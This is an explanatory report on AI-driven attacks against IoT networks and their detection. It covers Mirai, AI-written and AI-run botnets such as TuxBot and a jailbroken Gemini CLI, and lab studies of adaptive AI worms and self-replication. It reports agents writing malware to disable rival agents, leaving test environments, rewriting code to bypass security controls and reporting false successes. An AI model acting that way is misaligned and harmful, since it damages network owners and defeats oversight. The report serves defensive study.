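# AI-driven attacks on Internet of Things networks: how they could escape human and automated detection, and what defends against them

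## What is an IoT network, and how are attacks on it detected?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of objects that contain a small computer and a network connection, such as security cameras, television boxes, thermostats, door locks and factory sensors. An IoT network includes these devices, the gateways that link them to the internet, and the servers they exchange data with. Criminals hijack the devices in large numbers, usually to attack someone else. Defenders use software and teams of analysts to look for signs of this in the network's traffic. Both sides now use artificial intelligence (AI). Many detectors are trained models, and attackers can have an AI system write their malicious software or even run the attack. Whether such an attack could go unnoticed, and what would still protect the network if it did, depends largely on the devices themselves and on how detection works.

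### The devices and their weaknesses

*Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses. An IoT device has at least one sensor or actuator, to measure or change something in the physical world, and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A home router hardly fits this definition, but security researchers and prosecutors still count routers as IoT devices because attackers hijack them in the same way and for the same purposes.

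An attacker who compromises the digital part of an IoT object also affects its physical behaviour, and every device added to a system is another opportunity to break into it (Salayma, 2023, *Risk and Threat Mitigation Techniques in Internet of Things (IoT) Environments*). The survey quotes an estimate of 14.4 billion connected IoT devices worldwide in 2022.

Much of the weakness of IoT devices comes from their low price and long service life. Makers work under strict cost limits, as Fagan and colleagues note, while customers often expect the product to last for decades. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) lists the resulting problems: weak default passwords, management services left open to the internet, updates that depend on the vendor's continued interest, and very little logging, which leaves investigators few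 traces of an attack. The devices also have little processing capacity, memory and power, which makes it hard to install the protective software used on laptops. A slowdown in a device such as a smart plug is likely to go unnoticed, because nobody sits in front of it all day.

Bitdefender's *The 2025 IoT Security Landscape Report* (2025) draws on data from 6.1 million homes in the US, Australia and Europe. The company sells protection for home networks, so it has an interest in the subject. The average home had 22 connected devices, including phones and computers, and faced about 29 attacks a day. The number of attacks is less alarming than it sounds, because more than 93% of what the company's software intercepted at routers was port scanning, in which automated programs try one network port after another to find out which ones answer. The figures on age are more worrying, because most households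 keep a television for five to eight years, far longer than its maker issues security patches.

Known software flaws made up 99.43% of the weaknesses that Bitdefender counted, and weak passwords only 0.27%. A device usually has one or two passwords and can have dozens of unpatched flaws, so these counts are a poor guide to how attackers get in, and passwords may still matter. Attackers also don't need to break into a device that arrives from the seller with malicious firmware already installed. The BADBOX botnet, which has more than a million devices by Bitdefender's account, includes many cheap streaming boxes and projectors infected this way.

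### Mirai, the standard example

Mirai, the best-studied attack on such devices, did not use AI. It was a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. The devices it infected formed a botnet, a set of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together. According to the US Justice Department, three Americans aged 20 and 21 pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating and operating the botnet, which included wireless cameras, routers and digital video recorders.

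Elie Bursztein of Google, who helped investigate the Mirai botnet, describes how it worked in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. An infected device tried internet addresses at random. When another device answered, Mirai tried a fixed list of 64 well-known default username and password combinations. If one worked, Mirai reported the device to a control server, and the device was then infected with the malware. The control servers later sent the infected devices targets for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines together send a target more traffic than its connection or servers can handle.

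Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016 and at first doubled in size every 76 minutes. It had infected nearly 65,000 devices after 20 hours, then held at 200,000 to 300,000 for some time and peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, according to the investigators' study, as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. In September, a flood of traffic at 623 gigabits per second hit the website of security journalist Brian Krebs, and the company protecting it withdrew its support. On 21 October, an attack on Dyn, a firm whose servers translate website names into network addresses, left many people unable to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter. Bursztein considers these sites collateral damage in a war between gamers, since that variant's other targets were all related to gaming.

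Within weeks of the attack on Krebs, one of the malware's creators posted the source code on a criminal forum, and other groups built their own versions. One version exploited a flaw in how internet providers remotely manage customers' routers, so strong passwords didn't protect against it. It was also badly written, and in November it knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline while trying to infect them.

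*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) concluded that beginners' methods can compromise enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. Outside experts could see Mirai easily because it scanned so heavily. By its second day, it accounted for half of all the scans for one common remote-login service that reached the researchers' honeypots (decoy machines that wait for attackers). But the owners of infected cameras had little reason to suspect anything, and infections did not peak until almost four months after the first scan.

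In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, another member of the investigating team, explains that adapting Mirai to each new type of processor took human work, since somebody at least had to recompile the malware. He thinks the new element AI could bring is automating this work, and he expects that to change the economics of attack and defence more than the kinds of attack. Botnets have already grown without such automation. Kimwolf, a 2025 botnet, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. ITPro's *2026 in IoT attacks* (2026) reports that an attack linked to the Aisuru botnet reached 15.72 terabits per second in October 2025. That is about 25 times the size of the flood that hit Krebs.

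### From the camera to the analyst

Suppose a shop has a camera that sends video to its maker's server. The video travels as small packets, all of which pass through the gateway. Software there groups the packets from each connection into a flow and reduces the flow to a few numbers, called features: its duration, the number of packets and bytes, the protocol, and the time between packets. Other features describe the device over a period, such as how many different addresses it has contacted in the last minute.

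An intrusion detection system (IDS) reads these rows and raises an alert when one looks like an attack. If someone hijacks the camera and uses it to search for more devices to attack, it opens hundreds of very short connections to addresses it has never contacted, and its row of numbers changes sharply. The alert goes to a security operations centre, where a team decides which alerts to investigate. An analyst checks what the device is, what it normally does and whether a recent firmware update might explain the change, then dismisses the alert, keeps watching or disconnects the camera.

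The features that Tolay recommends come from packet headers, so the detector never examines the content. This protects the owner's privacy and saves computing time, but the detector can't distinguish two flows whose header features match, even if their contents differ. Calculating the features also takes memory and processor time on a small gateway, and an IDS that waits for a longer stretch of traffic produces its result later. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* places trained detectors on the servers that process the devices' data, because those servers have more computing power. Tolay prefers the gateway because it can respond immediately.

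The analyst works mostly from the alert, so a written explanation that a camera has tried to reach an unusual number of destinations is much more helpful than a risk score alone. In Tolay's design, which has not yet been built, the gateway may also temporarily slow or block traffic on its own, with stricter safeguards for devices such as hospital monitors, where a wrong decision could hurt someone. Private homes have no security operations centre, so at best, software in the router blocks the attacks it recognises.

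### How an IDS decides

The oldest method is signature detection. An analyst writes a pattern that identifies a known attack, and the IDS compares all traffic with a list of such patterns. This works well for known attacks and produces few false alarms, but a new or modified attack may match nothing on the list. Attackers can also avoid triggering simple threshold rules, such as a maximum number of connections per minute, by staying below the limit.

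An IDS that uses anomaly detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags deviations, so it can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before. This method suits a camera fairly well because a camera does the same few things every day. But its normal behaviour changes when the maker updates the firmware or moves to another cloud service, or when the owner changes their habits, and the IDS may then raise false alarms.

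A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmless traffic and attacks which combinations of features separate the two. It can generalise to attacks that resemble the ones in its training data. It is hard to tell from published scores how far it generalises because, as Tolay stresses, a good result on a recorded dataset does not establish that a detector will work on a live network with a small gateway. Real systems often combine several methods.

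Two numbers describe how well any of them performs. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. An invented example with 10,000 flows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless flows | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate here is 95 / 100 = 95%, and the false-alarm rate is 99 / 9,900 = 1%. Both are needed because accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly, can mislead. It is 98.96% here, but a detector that never raised an alert would score 99%. An operator can make the detector more sensitive, which normally raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. It also matters whether one counts flows or devices. A hijacked camera that scans the internet produces thousands of flows, so a detector can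 miss many of them and still catch the camera, whereas a quiet attack may consist of only a few flows. More than half of the 194 alerts here are false, and that share rises as attacks become rarer.

### What "malevolent AI" can mean here

People use the phrase "AI attack" for different things, and much of the confusion concerns AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model receives a goal and proposes a step, a program carries out the step and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next step. An agent can read an error message and try something else, whereas Mirai moved on if none of its 64 passwords worked. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that language models without special training in cybersecurity could succeed in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines once they had a suitable toolkit.

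In an AI-built attack, people use AI to write the software, which then runs without any AI. An example would be a version of Mirai that a language model had adapted to twenty new processor types.

In an AI-run attack, a person sets the goal and an AI agent chooses the steps during the attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) describes a September 2025 case in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack technology firms and government agencies rather than IoT devices. Human operators did as little as 10 to 20 percent of the work.

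A self-directed attack is one that an AI system starts or extends without a person asking for it. The clearest example so far comes from an Anthropic experiment, reported in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, in which three copies of the same model each had to translate one shared program into a different programming language. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* adds that nobody had told the agents about one another. Within four hours, they had written self-replicating malware to disable their rivals. The researchers had arranged the conflict, so the result does not show how often this would happen elsewhere, though Anthropic says it modelled the test on behaviour seen in real deployments.

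In an AI-run attack, a person sets the goal, even if no one takes part in the attack itself. In a self-directed attack, the AI sets its own goal. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), copied itself across a simplified network without human help. This counts as AI-run because self-copying was the task the researchers were testing. Anthropic states that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

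An IDS on the gateway can't detect any of this directly, because packets carry no mark of who or what composed them. The indirect signs probably differ, though. AI-built malware tends to behave alike on every device until somebody produces a new version, so one signature can catch many copies. An agent can vary its steps from device to device, but its model has to run either on an outside machine, which the hijacked device must stay in contact with, or on the cheap devices themselves, where parts of the job could take days.

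### The forecast of 2018

The idea of AI-driven attacks on these devices is older than the agents. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI hacking tools to choose targets better, evade detection and respond to changes in a target's behaviour. One of their illustrative scenarios describes a fictional ransomware program called WannaLaugh, which criminals keep updating to exploit new flaws found by AI-assisted tools. It infects a vulnerable IoT device on a Wi-Fi network and waits there for phones and laptops to join. It hits hundreds of millions of devices, and the emergency countermeasures then wreck millions more.

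At the time, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack. They added that such an attack might be hard to recognise, because a botnet run with AI can look much like one that relies on human labour or simple automation. They did know of laboratory work, including a model that generated web addresses for malware to report to. Neither people nor detectors could tell these addresses from legitimate ones.

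Their general direction has proved more accurate than their timing. The espionage campaign of September 2025, the first publicly known case of its kind, came more than two years after the five-year window had closed. By June 2026, however, there were enough real cases for *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) to sort a year's worth of them by technique. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws in real software, and that they improved dramatically in 2026. Before that improvement, Halstead and Righetti had asked cybersecurity experts and practised forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop top-grade exploits within three months. The median answers were 2031 and 2029 respectively, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both conservative.

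## How have attackers used AI against connected devices so far?

Only one of the best-documented cases of attackers using AI involves malware for IoT devices, a botnet called TuxBot v3 Evolution. A language model wrote a large part of it. In the other cases, AI agents carried out parts of the attack themselves, but against ordinary computers, websites and cloud accounts. Many of the methods they used could also work against cameras and routers, and these cases give some early evidence of how easy AI-run attacks are to notice.

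### TuxBot, a botnet written with AI

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its analysis of the TuxBot malware in July 2026, after recovering the complete source code and compiled versions. TuxBot spreads much like Mirai, and customers can order DDoS attacks through its control server. It can try 1,496 username and password pairs, compared with Mirai's 64. It also contains exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws, for more than 30 families of IoT devices.

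TuxBot's developer, who may have worked alone, took parts of the code from older botnets, including Mirai and Aisuru, and from a public DDoS tool, and took the passwords from an existing list. A language model wrote new modules, adapted exploits and produced code for the control server. The model's working notes are still in the files. They contain interruptions and corrections, refer to the developer as "the user", and at one point seem to show uncertainty about whether the model should remember code it wrote earlier. About 60 files still begin with the model's warning that the code is only for education and authorised security research.

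TuxBot's build system automatically compiles the malware for 17 types of processor. Michael Bailey, who helped investigate Mirai, expected AI to take over this kind of work. But ordinary scripts can do it too, so it is hard to tell how much time the model saved.

By Unit 42's estimate, about 70% of the version it recovered works:

| Part of TuxBot | Condition |
|---|---|
| Searching for devices and guessing passwords | Mostly works |
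| Main control channel | Works |
| Backup control channels | Three of five work |
| DDoS attacks | Work, but 78 listed attack types share six routines, one of them an empty placeholder |
| Exploits for software flaws | Mostly broken |
| Hiding on the device | Works |
| Changing its own code | Never runs |

The exploits failed for several unrelated reasons. Sixteen are complete, but no other part of the program calls them. Others are in a package that the malware rejects, because the tool that creates the package gives it a different label from the one the malware checks for. Four more are unreadable because the developer changed an encryption key without re-encrypting them. The scanner for web login pages can find a working password but never sends it to the control server.

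Unit 42 attributes most of the faults to the use of AI, but its account of the encryption key error is inconsistent. It lists the error among those the model introduced, but also says the developer caused it by changing the key. Either way, the developer shipped convincing-looking code without checking it properly. For example, comments in the control server's code describe a strong method of protecting the operators' passwords, but the code uses a different method and formats the result to look as if it came from the strong one.

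TuxBot has spread beyond its developer's test machines, but nobody has shown how far. The first sample appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, on 20 January 2026. It was a test build, set up to contact a control server on its own machine. A live control server was visible on the internet from 5 March, and on 22 April, Palo Alto Networks' monitoring found six finished versions for several processor types. Unit 42 concludes that the operator was deploying TuxBot, but it doesn't say how many devices were infected and reports no DDoS attack on a real victim.

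The April versions may have fewer faults. The researchers used a few prompts to a language model to repair a backup control channel and recover the four unreadable exploits, and the operator could have done the same. Other repairs would take more work. The exploit package, for example, would still fail if someone corrected its label, because the tool that creates it also leaves out a necessary instruction.

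Nothing in Unit 42's analysis suggests that AI made TuxBot harder to detect. It hides on a device using old IoT malware tricks, such as taking the names of normal system processes. The component for changing its code, which could have made signatures less useful, never runs. TuxBot's password guessing produces much the same burst of short connections as Mirai's.

### Kimwolf, a far larger botnet

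Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices, is a much greater threat than TuxBot, but there is no public evidence that AI had any part in it. Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* traces the botnet to August 2024, when its operators infected Linux-based IoT devices under the name Aisuru. Around August 2025, they moved on to Android television boxes, which they infect with separate malware.

Some of these boxes ship with a debugging interface switched on that lets anyone on the same home network install software without a password. Kimwolf's operators get into the home network through residential proxy services, which route their customers' traffic through ordinary household connections. A router that blocks unexpected connections from the internet may not stop them, because they come in through a proxy already running inside the home.

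Version 7, which Unit 42 discovered in February 2026, no longer searches for new victims or guesses passwords. Separate programs apparently handle infection now, so an infected box doesn't produce the scanning traffic that made Mirai visible. One of its floods imitates a complete web browser, so the target has difficulty telling the attack from real visitors. After takedowns in December 2025, the operators added backup ways for infected boxes to find the control server.

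Unit 42's analysis of Kimwolf doesn't mention AI, but this is only weak evidence that the developers didn't use it. The researchers examined compiled programs, and compilation would have removed any working notes like those in TuxBot's comments. Even if a model wrote some of the code, unprotected television boxes and the proxies that lead to them explain much of Kimwolf's growth.

Attackers can also use AI earlier, to look for flaws in devices. According to the security vendor Secure Blink, Google reported that a group linked to China had an AI model examine firmware from the router maker TP-Link. This account is second-hand and includes no mention of a resulting attack. Such research wouldn't show up on a victim's network, though the model's provider might notice it.

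### The Gemini botnet

The best view of an AI-run attack comes from the attacker's own records. TrendAI Research's *Six Minutes to Compromise* draws on 200 logs of sessions between a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro" and Google's Gemini CLI, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer. The logs cover about a month in March and April 2026. He controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and had access to its database. The computers ran Windows and were not IoT devices. He had jailbroken the agent, bypassing many of its safety limits, by presenting himself as an authorised security tester.

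On 23 March, he needed a new control server because firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block connections to the old one. He had the agent write a plain-English summary of the old system, then gave it a one-line instruction to study the migration. Within six minutes, the agent had started the new server on a rented machine and fixed two connection errors. But when he came back from a break, no infected computers had connected. The agent found that traffic was going to both servers and told him to shut the old one down. The botnet was fully back two hours and 40 minutes after he had started, so the six minutes in the title cover only setting up the server.

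From then on, he ran the botnet by asking the agent in Russian which machines were online or what files they held. TrendAI estimates that Gemini did all of the coding and 90% of the debugging, and it counted 59 unprompted suggestions from the agent during the migration. It also says the man did 11% of the work himself, based on his share of the text in the logs. This is a rough measure, because choosing a victim or deciding what to steal takes few words.

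The agent refused when the attacker asked for a program that would spread across a network and infect as many machines as possible. TrendAI found that when he couldn't get around a refusal, he moved on to something else. Such refusals matter for IoT networks because Mirai grew so large by spreading itself. An open-weight model may not offer the same protection, since its developer can't monitor how people use it or close their accounts.

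On another occasion, he tried to break into a company's internal systems, but the session became so long that the model lost track of the task. Despite so much automation, the wider campaign cracked only 29 WordPress administrator accounts, infiltrated one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet, according to another report by TrendAI Research.

The malware was simple and had no features for avoiding detection. Each infected computer requested commands from the server every five seconds. A single request looks much like an ordinary web page visit, but the regular repetition is easier to recognise. TrendAI recommends watching for such behaviour instead of relying on file names or web addresses, because an agent can replace those within minutes. This advice also suits IoT networks, where a thermostat that contacts an unfamiliar server every few seconds should stand out.

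In May 2026, TrendAI's researchers came across the man's infrastructure, which exposed his entire working environment. By TrendAI's account, the clinic's defences played no part in the discovery.

### An agent that uses other people's AI

In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured another agent's instructions with a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent's operators designed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including scanning for targets, stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. They gave it about 74 tools, some for managing botnets, and instructions that disguised password theft as normal software development.

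The agent searches for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan its attacks. The owners pay for the computing, while the attacker stays anonymous and has no account for an AI company to close. The agent therefore targets AI servers and other internet-facing systems, and the report doesn't mention IoT devices. Symantec's researchers call the agent "self-directed", but its operators gave it a goal, so it belongs with the AI-run attacks.

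It isn't clear how well the agent works. The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but these include all traffic that reached it, not only this agent's. The honeypot also didn't run any of the attacker's tools. Symantec therefore knows what the operators intended, but not how many break-ins they achieved.

The model only does the planning, so a scanned target receives traffic from the agent's tools and none from the model. Blocking AI services on a network of cameras would therefore not stop this kind of attack.

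### Google's November report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes exploit_agent, a fully autonomous system that attackers used against real targets. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers do this, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an AI agent that waits for updates to popular web applications and compares the code before and after each update to find the flaw it fixed. The agent then writes an exploit and launches it without human approval. A person had built the system and connected it to several language models, and it was labelled a "pilot" in a settings file comment. Google's researchers found it because the operator had left the server exposed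 to the internet.

The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed particularly interested in French websites. But Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* points out that Google doesn't say how many break-ins succeeded. The targets were websites, but the method could also suit IoT devices well, because a published fix reveals a flaw that remains on the many devices without the update. However, makers usually distribute firmware in compiled form, which is harder to compare than the readable code of many web applications.

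Other attackers use ready-made AI tools. The best known is ARTEX, which its developer released for free in July 2026, supposedly for authorised security tests. Attackers have since used it against targets including South Korean financial institutions and customers of a cloud backup service. Help Net Security quotes Google as saying that such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity". They leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code.

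@IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* reports that while ARTEX was exploring its permissions in one cloud account, the logs recorded 27 events in 23 seconds, far faster than a person would normally work. It also describes an attack on a Linux business system in which error messages suggested that several agents were overwriting one another's work. In one campaign, the attackers typically took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. At that speed, analysts may have too little time to stop an attack even if a detector flags it correctly.

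These traces would help less on an IoT network, where the defender has few device logs and depends mostly on network traffic. Some ARTEX attacks failed because protective software on the victims' computers stopped the intruder from moving to other machines, but few IoT devices have such software. A patient attacker could also have the agent work more slowly. Google expects the tools to become stealthier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

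Some AI-run attacks already blend in better. Help Net Security describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and used AI agents there to steal thousands of passwords and keys belonging to others. The attack traffic came from the organisation's legitimate addresses, and the agents kept switching between addresses on their own. They finished in less than six hours.

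### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI models under test also entered outside systems without being told to. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that in July, for example, OpenAI's experimental agents left their test environment and got into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face. Not everyone would call such agents "rogue", which suggests they had turned against their makers. Gizmodo writes of "mindless, reward-hacking bots", meaning software that does whatever raises its score on a task.

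### Why known cases are a poor guide

Several of these attacks came to light because the attackers were careless. The Gemini user, the operator of exploit_agent and the group that attacked South Korean banks with ARTEX all left their systems exposed. The ARTEX group's public folders contained prompts and records of its AI sessions. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the folders had been open for about seven weeks before the security company CrowdStrike published its findings. The agent Symantec reported was caught by a honeypot. Attackers who secure their own servers and avoid honeypots are less likely to appear in public reports, and they may well be better at avoiding detection in general.

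Researchers can't tell from the number of known attacks how many there were in total. If they know of ten AI-run attacks, the total could be ten, or about a thousand if they notice only one in a hundred. A search by the internet-scanning company Censys suggests that the gap may be wide. It found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control page open to the internet, many more than would be expected from the few known campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*.

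About 650 of those machines had identical configurations within two blocks of addresses, so there may have been only about 815 separate installations. Some probably belong to legitimate testers. Censys found other tools that it classes as threats on 155 of the machines, but this category includes an ordinary scanning program by ARTEX's own developer. But ARTEX doesn't need a public control page, so Censys would have missed any installation behind a firewall.

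Investigators may detect an attack without realising that the attacker used AI. Unit 42 could recognise the model's output in TuxBot because it had the source code, and TrendAI had the attacker's conversations. Investigators who find only a compiled program on a hacked camera would have much less evidence of AI use.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI is behind a large share of attacks. In March 2026, Google's Mandiant unit, which investigates many break-ins, did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were a direct result of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Security companies also have a commercial interest in publicising AI attacks. Google, for example, introduced an AI-based defence product in response to the threats in its November report, according to Khaama Press. Researchers at the security company Check Point also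 found that AI agents in ARTEX still fail and sometimes report successes that never happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

To measure what share of attacks a detector misses, researchers need to know about every attack, including those that raised no alert, so they usually launch the attacks themselves on a test network.

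## What can AI agents do to connected devices in laboratory tests?

In 2026, three research teams let AI agents attack test networks to see whether the agents could break into devices, or spread from one to another, without a person choosing the steps. Because the teams ran the attacks themselves, they could count failures as well as successes. None set out to measure whether a detector would flag the attacks, so the results are much better evidence of how well agents adapt than of how well they avoid detection.

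### VEXAIoT and the practice router

Testing an IoT device for weaknesses normally takes a security professional a lot of manual work. Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *VEXAIoT*, asked whether AI agents could do the whole job. They built a system of two agents, both using OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1. The first agent scans the target, looks up known flaws in the software it finds and plans a sequence of attacks. The second carries out each attack and returns the result. If an attack fails, the first agent passes the reason to the second, which tries a different approach.

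The main target was IoTGoat, router firmware that its makers deliberately filled with common weaknesses for people to practise on. It ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) alongside the attacker's machine and an ordinary user's computer. The agents tried ten attacks 20 times each and succeeded in 189 of the 200 attempts. The attacks included recovering a default password, intercepting an administrator's login, opening a back door and copying personal records from a database. Six attacks worked every time, and the two least reliable worked 16 times out of 20.

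Swinea and colleagues then tried three attacks on Metasploitable2, a practice system that isn't specific to IoT. The agents succeeded in 58 of 60 attempts, bringing the total to 247 successes in 260 attempts, or 95%. All ten attacks on IoTGoat took about eight and a half minutes when run one after another, and less than four minutes when the agents ran some of them at the same time.

Seven of the 13 failures happened because the model refused to help. In five others, the agents wrote faulty commands and failed to correct them, and in the last, the model made something up. An attacker who used an open-weight model might avoid the refusals. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that nobody has yet found a robust way to build safeguards into such models, and that practically any published method of removing them works.

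The agents achieved the 95% success rate on practice systems with deliberately built-in weaknesses. The user gave them the target's address, and the attacker's machine was already on the same local network. The rate therefore doesn't measure how many of the IoT devices in people's homes an agent could break into. A real attacker first has to find a device that has a suitable flaw and is within reach. If 2 in 100 cameras met both conditions (an invented figure), equally reliable agents would get into 0.95 × 2%, or 1.9%, of all cameras.

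The 260 attempts were 13 attacks, each repeated 20 times on one of two systems, so the 95% success rate measures how consistently the agents repeat the same attacks. Even an attack that worked all 20 times could have a long-run failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Some of the successes were also modest. In one attack, success meant turning a web page's background red, which shows that the attacker's code ran but does no harm in itself.

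VEXAIoT is therefore better evidence of reliability than of adaptability. The agents worked out which attacks to run first, since six of the attacks needed a password from an earlier one, and they recovered from some errors. But the weaknesses were all well known, and many had ready-made exploits.

Swinea and colleagues don't describe any intrusion detection on the test network. One of the ten attacks deletes the router's logs to hide activity, and it worked in all 20 attempts. The logs would have shown, for example, that someone had opened a new port. Many cheap devices keep their logs only on the device itself, so deleting them could hamper an investigation. But it wouldn't affect an intrusion detection system on a separate gateway, which would have its own record of the initial scan.

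### A worm that plans each attack

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so it stops spreading once people patch those flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a worm could instead generate a separate attack for each machine it reaches. They built such a worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single powerful graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs large AI models.

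On a machine with a suitable GPU, the worm can install a copy of the model. On a smaller machine, such as an IoT device, it installs only the agent's program, which sends requests to a copy of the model elsewhere. If a machine hosting the model goes offline, the agents switch to another, so defenders cannot stop the worm by shutting down a single server. An AI company cannot stop it by closing an account either, because the worm runs its own copies of the model.

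A model of this size hacks poorly on its own. It loses track of passwords it has found, repeats attacks that have already failed and tries to take full control of machines before gaining access to them. Guan and colleagues compensated with software around the model that divides the job into stages, checks that each stage has succeeded before starting the next, and keeps a record of every target. The software also gives the model reference material on the type of weakness involved. Copies of the worm share stolen passwords and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time.

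The test network consisted of 33 virtual machines running various versions of Linux and Windows, which stood in for servers, workstations and IoT devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one that the WannaCry worm used in 2017, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one machine and left it alone for seven days. The worm could alter its own logs, so they also checked directly which machines it had taken over.

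On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and had a copy running on 20.4 (62%). In two of the runs, it reached a seventh generation of copies. It took about five days to reach half of the network, whereas Mirai at first doubled in size every 76 minutes. The worm is slower because its model has to answer hundreds of queries for every target.

The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of its attempts but gained administrator access in 44%. In most failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but the code was faulty. When one copy of the worm failed, another could try the same machine later. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, the probability that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.56³, or about 82%. This estimate is too high for the hardest machines, and the worm did slow down once mainly those were left.

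The best evidence that the worm can adapt comes from three extra machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, this information included instructions for exploiting them, so the worm didn't discover anything new, but it could use the instructions without anyone rewriting the worm's code. That matters for IoT networks because so many devices stay unpatched.

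Several simplifications helped the worm. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach all the others, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. In the main runs, a shared pool of GPUs ran the model, so the worm didn't have to wait for overloaded hardware or install its own model. When the researchers tested installation separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The model also made too many errors when it tried to copy the worm to another machine, so the researchers wrote tools to do most of that work and left the model to handle problems such as missing permissions. Some of the worm's adaptability therefore came from the people who built it. With the copying tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had entered.

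The 33 machines ran no detection software, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, partly to make their work less useful to criminals. The worm therefore left many traces. Infected machines contacted their controllers through unusual ports, and the worm added its own login keys to machines and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another.

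The agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machine where it was running, although nobody had told it to improve itself. This was the closest behavior to avoiding detection in any of the three studies, though it isn't the same thing.

### Fifteen TV boxes and one slow model

The worm needed GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, which are common in data centres and some companies but not in homes. Two researchers at Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether much cheaper hardware would be enough. Their study, published on 12 October, contains three separate tests, which news reports have tended to run together:

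| Test | Who or what did the work | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a large model on cheap devices | The researchers | 15 real TV boxes | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | Nine types of hardware | Worked on eight |
| Spreading from device to device | GLM-5.2, a much larger model | Eight emulated Android devices | All eight in four of five trials |

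The first test used off-brand Android boxes that cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. They ran a version of Google's Gemma model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which was far too big for any one box. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, the researchers split the model so that each box calculated two of its layers. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second.

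At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes, and a hundred replies take a day and a half. The worm built by Guan and colleagues needed hundreds of queries for each target, so it makes sense that Zhou and Freeman expect an AI botnet on such hardware to need days to double in size. In practice it might grow even more slowly, because the 15 boxes shared one local network. Few homes have more than one or two boxes, and boxes in different homes would have to exchange their results over the internet.

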